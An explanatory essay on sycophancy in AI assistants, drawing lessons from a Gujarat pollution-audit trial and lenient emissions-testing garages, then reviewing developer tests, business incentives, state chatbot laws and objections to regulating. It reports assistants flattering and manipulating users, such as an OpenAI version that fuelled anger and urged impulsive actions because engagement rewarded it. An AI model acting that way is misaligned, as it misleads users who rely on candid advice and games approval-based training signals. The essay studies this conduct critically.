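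Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories under the old system, where the auditors did not expect these checks. The table, derived from the study's estimates, shows how many readings were within the legal limit.

| System | According to the auditor | According to the repeat measurement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

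The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the new one reduced that by 0.21. For dust from factory boilers, auditors under the old system reported 73% of factories at between 75 and 100% of the legal limit, but only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range. The auditors had apparently picked numbers low enough to be legal but not so low that they looked suspicious.

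In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations when the factory had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

Actual pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at factories in both groups and found average levels 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group made the estimate larger, and limiting the weight of the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

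The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the factories that cleaned up were mostly far above it. The regulator rarely closed or threatened to close a factory for slightly exceeding the limit, but it did in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters the strongest reason to pollute less.

### What the remedy depended on

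The trial tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Some would probably have done little alone. Better-paid auditors could have kept the extra money without doing better audits. Repeat measurements would have made cheating riskier, but a reputation for leniency would still have been valuable as long as factories chose their auditors. If the researchers had assigned auditors at the old price, the fee would not have covered the work.

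The accuracy bonus probably mattered, even though factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. When it began, pollution readings under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with those under the old one. Factories are unlikely to have become that much dirtier at the start of a new year, so auditors had probably still been understating pollution. But this comparison was not randomized, so something else might have changed at the same time.

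The repeat checks and the bonus both require a truth that can be measured. A second team can sample the same wastewater and compare its number with the auditor's. The bonus rewarded accuracy instead of strictness, so an auditor who exaggerated pollution would have lost money too. Outsiders could verify an assistant's factual answers with repeat checks, but not its opinion on who was right in a quarrel.

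Random assignment and central payment require an authority that can impose them. Gujarat's regulator could make factories accept an auditor because a factory that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the factories in the trial submitted none in a typical year. A government could hardly assign people an AI assistant, and if it did, they could easily consult another one.

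Central payment might be possible in other professions, and some evidence suggests that who pays matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. But an assistant's user is both the customer and the person being judged, so having the person who relies on the judgment pay for it would not remove the conflict.

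The trial also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges that repeated the measurements might have started colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Clients who know the result is false

A driver who looks for a lenient garage usually knows that the car may pollute too much to pass, and the factories in Gujarat presumably knew that their audits were unreliable. In both cases, the pollution harms other people. A flattered user, by contrast, often bears the harm and may not know that the praise was undeserved.

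A public list of the garages that pass the most cars would help drivers find a lenient one, while a reliable list of the most sycophantic assistants could help users who want accurate answers avoid them. But people who haven't noticed that they were harmed are unlikely to demand such a list, whereas a factory's neighbors may be able to see or smell its pollution.

The New York estimates are also a poor guide to how strongly competition affects assistants. Drivers, like patients who want a sick note, may search harder for leniency than users do for flattery. But garages can lose their licenses for cheating. In 2010, New York carried out nearly 7,000 checks of its testing stations, some undercover, and revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Without that threat, competition might have made the garages considerably more lenient.

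## What developers and lawmakers can do about flattery in assistants

New York can revoke the license of a garage that passes cars that should fail emissions tests, but no American agency licenses AI assistants. Developers themselves have therefore introduced most measures against sycophancy. States have also begun to regulate chatbots, mainly to protect children.

### Changing what training rewards

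Developers can intervene earliest by changing the reward signals, for instance by giving thumbs ratings less weight. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Dropping them would lose that information, much as Medicare lost a measure of untreated pain when it removed its pain questions. A company can reduce the weight on its own, but outsiders can't see how the signals are weighted, so they have to judge the change by the finished model.

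Developers can also change how paid raters judge answers. In December 2025, a group of state attorneys general asked 13 AI companies to train all their raters in company policy on sycophantic outputs. Raters who know the policy can mark down answers that merely agree with the user, but users rating their own conversations have no such guidance. Written guidance can backfire, though. When Bhattacharjee's team had a model write instructions for grading supportiveness, the instructions rewarded answers that validated the user's views.

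### Asking later whether the advice helped

Thumbs ratings record what a user thinks during the conversation. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should also reward outcomes over the following days or weeks, such as less regret or more progress toward the user's goals. The closest professional parallel is judging teachers by how their students do in later courses.

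The difficulty is knowing which answer deserves the credit or blame. A user who had forty conversations last month may regret a decision without knowing which of them led to it. That is a serious problem for training, but less so for choosing between two versions of an assistant. A company can give the versions to random groups, ask both groups three months later whether they regret a decision they discussed, and compare the totals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, it needs roughly this many replies for each version:

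16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the share of people with regrets and *d* is the difference in that share between the groups, each of which uses a different version. Detecting a difference between 10% and 11% takes about 15,000 replies per group. If one person in twenty answers, the company has to ask 300,000 people per group, which is easy with as many users as ChatGPT has.

Time is a bigger obstacle, because OpenAI updates its models so often that it might release the next version before a three-month test ended. People who left because of bad advice might also not answer the survey. A company wouldn't lose users by running the survey, but it might if it acted on the results and people preferred the version that serves them worse.

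### Tests that can block a release

In May 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good, relying on staff impressions or rough measurements if necessary. Under that policy, OpenAI could have blocked HH because the team that tested it had misgivings. OpenAI also said it might let volunteers try some versions before launch, though volunteers are probably more like the users who complained about HH than those who enjoyed it.

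The company still has to decide what to do when tests disagree. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card (a developer's published report on how it tested a model), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol handled self-harm worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations with difficult users. OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers when it tried the model with real users, so it released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. This live test was at least better evidence of safety than HH's, because it counted undesirable answers instead of measuring users' approval.

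OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports progress on emotional reliance among users under 18. Its safety tests cover mental health and emotional reliance but include no score for sycophancy. Sycophancy is a separate problem, since an assistant can endorse a bad business plan without encouraging anyone to depend on it. Earlier OpenAI models do have sycophancy scores. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a site that collects test results, lists 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better.

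Anthropic scores its models for sycophancy directly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and a less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, describes about 4,100 test sessions per model. In each session, one AI model sets up a situation and plays the user, and another scores the conversation on several dozen traits. These include sycophancy, defined as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Encouraging delusions is scored separately. The new model was less sycophantic overall than earlier ones.

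The size of such an improvement is hard to interpret because the judge scores every conversation for sycophancy, including those that give the model little opportunity to flatter. Suppose a model scores 8 out of 10 in one scenario in twenty and 1 in all the others, for an average of 1.35. If a new version scores 4 in the difficult scenario, the average falls to 1.15, which looks like a small change even though the model is far less flattering in that scenario. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

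Anthropic's figures can't be compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic averages severity over scenarios that it mostly wrote itself, while OpenAI reports the percentage of acceptable answers in conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI also warns against comparing its scores with those in its earlier system cards, since its tests and graders change. Anthropic's judge was another Claude model, which might share the blind spots of the model it was judging. The nearest professional remedy is the repeat measurements in the Gujarat trial, but an outside team made those.

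Anthropic also tracks the opposite fault, a discouraging or moralizing manner that it calls "wet blanket". Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on this and on warmth. Anthropic reported something similar for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026: sycophancy had "markedly improved", but wet-blanket replies increased slightly. Two releases don't prove that reducing one fault causes the other, but a company that measured only sycophancy could make its assistant needlessly harsh and consider the result a success.

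A single company can probably avoid making its assistant more flattering without losing many users, because people in the experiments showed little or no preference for more flattery than the default. Cutting flattery well below its rivals' level is riskier, because Naveed and Fain's participants were considerably less satisfied with the objective version of their assistant.

### Settings and requests for criticism

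Users can ask assistants to agree with them less, and Naveed and Fain's objective version showed that instructions have an effect. Besides asking for a critical persona, some of the Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues phrased their requests as commands or pretended to be somebody else. The only evidence that these methods work is the users' own reports, and people have to suspect flattery before they would try them.

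Even a setting that works well does little if few people turn it on. Suppose an assistant agrees when it shouldn't in 40% of difficult conversations, and a setting that makes it more critical halves that rate. If 10% of users choose the setting, the overall rate falls only to 38%. Cutting the default rate by a tenth would lower it to 36% and would also help people who never open the menu. There is little public evidence on how many people choose such settings. After GPT-4o stopped being the default, 0.1% of users picked it, but most users did not have that option.

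People who do use the menu may also choose more flattery. In the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, most participants picked the sycophantic assistant over the neutral and challenging ones, and this preference did not vary detectably with the topic they discussed.

Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose a role instead of a tone. A "concierge" does what the user asks, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with them, and a "coach" challenges them. The assistant would have to explain its objections briefly, and the user could overrule it. This resembles a delayed prescription, where the doctor recommends waiting but leaves the decision to the patient. The same person might choose a coach when preparing for a difficult negotiation and a collaborator after a bereavement.

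Settings that let users ask for less agreement are the easiest measure for a single company to adopt, because they affect only the users who turn them on. They are unlikely to help the people who most need candid answers, because those people probably won't choose them.

### Publishing comparisons

Users could choose a more candid assistant if they knew which one it was. Conlon and Schwardmann have compared 102 models, and Anthropic has released its auditing tool, Petri, for anyone to use. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that its own models had done best in a sycophancy comparison using Petri. A company may gain users by publishing good results but has good reason to withhold bad ones, so outsiders need to make the comparisons. The attorneys general asked companies to let academics and civil society groups test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval.

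Users might use published sycophancy scores to find agreeable assistants, just as Cornell students used published median grades to find easy courses. Few people would knowingly pick an assistant labeled "most sycophantic", but the same score labeled "most supportive" might attract them. In Ibrahim's study, participants who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say that it understood them best.

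A sycophancy comparison would be safer in the hands of buyers who choose assistants for other people. An employer is harmed when an assistant gives its staff bad advice, so it has a reason to want candor. A comparison aimed at companies, schools and clinics might therefore do more good than one aimed at the public, though nobody seems to have tested either.

The comparison would also have to use the product people get. Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 Maverick differed from the model people could download, and many assistants agree more with a user when they have information about that user. Testers should use ordinary accounts with memory switched on and not announce the test.

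### Subscriptions and advertising

A company that charges a monthly fee for its assistant seems to have less reason to keep people talking than one that relies on advertising. OpenAI made a version of this argument when it wrote that it expects people to subscribe for the long term if ChatGPT really helps them. But Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when less would be better for the user.

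This invented example compares a subscriber with a free user. The subscriber pays $20 a month, while the free user brings in 3 cents of advertising revenue per conversation. Each conversation costs the company 2 cents. Suppose flattery raises use from 100 to 120 conversations a month and the chance that a user stays another month from 90% to 91%. A user who stays with probability *r* each month is expected to last 1/(1 − *r*) months, so flattery extends the expected stay from 10 months to about 11.

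| User | Assistant | Profit per month | Expected total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | Candid | $18.00 | $180 |
| Subscriber | Flattering | $17.60 | $196 |
| Free, with advertising | Candid | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| Free, with advertising | Flattering | $1.20 | $13.30 |

Flattery increases the profit from a subscriber by 9% and from a free user by 33%. If it had no effect on how long people kept using the assistant, the company would lose $4 on the subscriber but still gain $2 on the free user. Subscriptions therefore remove the reward for longer conversations but still reward anything that makes people renew.

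OpenAI's history fits this. HH won its A/B test partly because people came back more often, and the "Code Orange" memo set a target for daily users. Both happened while advertising was only a plan. But most ChatGPT users did not pay, and a company that sold only subscriptions might have set different targets. Advertising would probably add to the pressure, because each additional conversation would bring in money.

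The closest remedy from another profession is paying doctors a salary. Salaried doctors in Norway granted somewhat less sick leave than other doctors, but they were still more generous to their own patients than to strangers at emergency centers. A single company could give up advertising, but it would then have to compete with free assistants that carry ads. Companies could more easily follow the attorneys general, who asked them to separate decisions about model safety from efforts to increase revenue, and to judge executives on safety as well as growth. Users would not notice these changes directly, but outsiders would find them hard to verify.

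### The attorneys general's letter

Forty-two attorneys general backed the December 2025 letter, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several makers of companion apps. The letter defines sycophancy as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. Its examples, such as "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions", repeat OpenAI's description of HH.

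The attorneys general requested 16 changes and asked for a commitment by January 16, 2026. Besides training raters and allowing outside tests, companies were to:

- test models for harmful sycophantic outputs before release, and publish the results
- recall a product if they could not stop dangerous outputs
- show a permanent warning on the screen where users type
- submit to independent audits that regulators could review
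- tell users directly if they had been exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic outputs.

The letter created no new legal duties, but it warned that sycophantic outputs might already violate state laws against defective products and deceptive practices. The warning is credible because eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults.

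### State laws on companion chatbots

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the laws of New York, California and Hawaii as already in force and the other nine as taking effect in 2027. The laws mostly require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, protect minors, respond to signs of a crisis and not pose as licensed professionals, and flattery is not a common theme among them.

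California's first law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It requires companies to have a protocol for mental health crises, block sexual content for minors and remind minors to take breaks (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). It lacks the stronger rules against manipulative engagement that Washington and Oregon adopted (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026). Both states' laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

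Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) comes closest to a rule against flattery. If a company knows a user is under 18, or aims its chatbot at minors, it must take reasonable measures against techniques that prolong an emotional relationship. These include "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", discouraging breaks, and feigning loneliness when a user wants to leave. Adults get only general protections, such as a reminder at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. The law covers chatbots that respond in a humanlike way and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, which might include a general assistant that remembers its users. Individuals can sue, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

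The rule's reach could depend on the word "designed". HH's excessive praise could have emerged from training without anyone at OpenAI planning it, and the company could have kept it because users came back. A court would have to decide whether praise kept for that reason was designed to prolong use. The rule also covers praise but not agreement, so it would not apply to an assistant that calmly tells a teenager they were right to drop a friend, although another part of the law covers outputs meant to isolate users from friends and family.

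Two newer laws go further to protect children. According to Levy, New York will ban a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 from January 1, 2027, and the state attorney general can seek to shut down a chatbot that violates the law. In September 2026, California required developers to assess their models' risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. The bills the governor signed also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

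Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's decisions through purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and are likely to cause significant harm. Ordinary flattery would probably not meet that standard, but an assistant that talked a user out of taking prescribed medicine might.

One advantage of a legal requirement over voluntary restraint is that it also applies to a company's rivals, so no company loses users by being the only one to comply. Harvard's cap on A's and compulsory checks of prescription databases work the same way. State laws offer only part of this advantage because their requirements differ. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states in 2026. A federal law would be more uniform, but Levy reports that Congress has done little and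 that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

### The case against intervening

Adults can reasonably want encouragement. Someone who has decided to train for a marathon may be tired of hearing about knee injuries, and an assistant that keeps raising them does not respect that decision. People may also resist heavy-handed guidance, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, which is why their proposed mode is optional. Autonomy is a weaker objection to measures that help people get the advice they think they are getting, because a user who asks whether a business plan is sound and receives flattery did not choose to be flattered.

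Some people also rely on affirmation. Noshin and colleagues describe users with trauma, mental health problems or isolation who sought it from ChatGPT, and conclude that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be misguided. Their evidence comes from Reddit posts, which can't show whether the comfort lasted. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral assistant, then imagined talking about it with someone close to them. Those who used the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to be understood, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough. Affirmation may displace some human support, but not for people who have nobody to talk to.

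The evidence of harm is also less consistent than calls for regulation suggest. In another experiment by Ibrahim's team, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant left people no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no worse at seeing that person's point of view, than a conversation with a neutral assistant. Cheng's team found that sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a relationship, but it compared those replies with ones that criticized the user. Some of that difference may come from the benefit of criticism rather than the harm of flattery. If so, removing flattery alone would achieve less than Cheng's results imply.

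Finally, a regulator would have to define sycophancy. Ibrahim's team includes all active affirmation of a user's views, while Anthropic includes only excessive affirmation. If someone who has left a violent partner asks whether that was right, the correct answer, "Yes, you were right to leave", is sycophantic under the first definition but not the second. If a company could be fined for that answer, it would have a reason to make its assistant present both sides instead.
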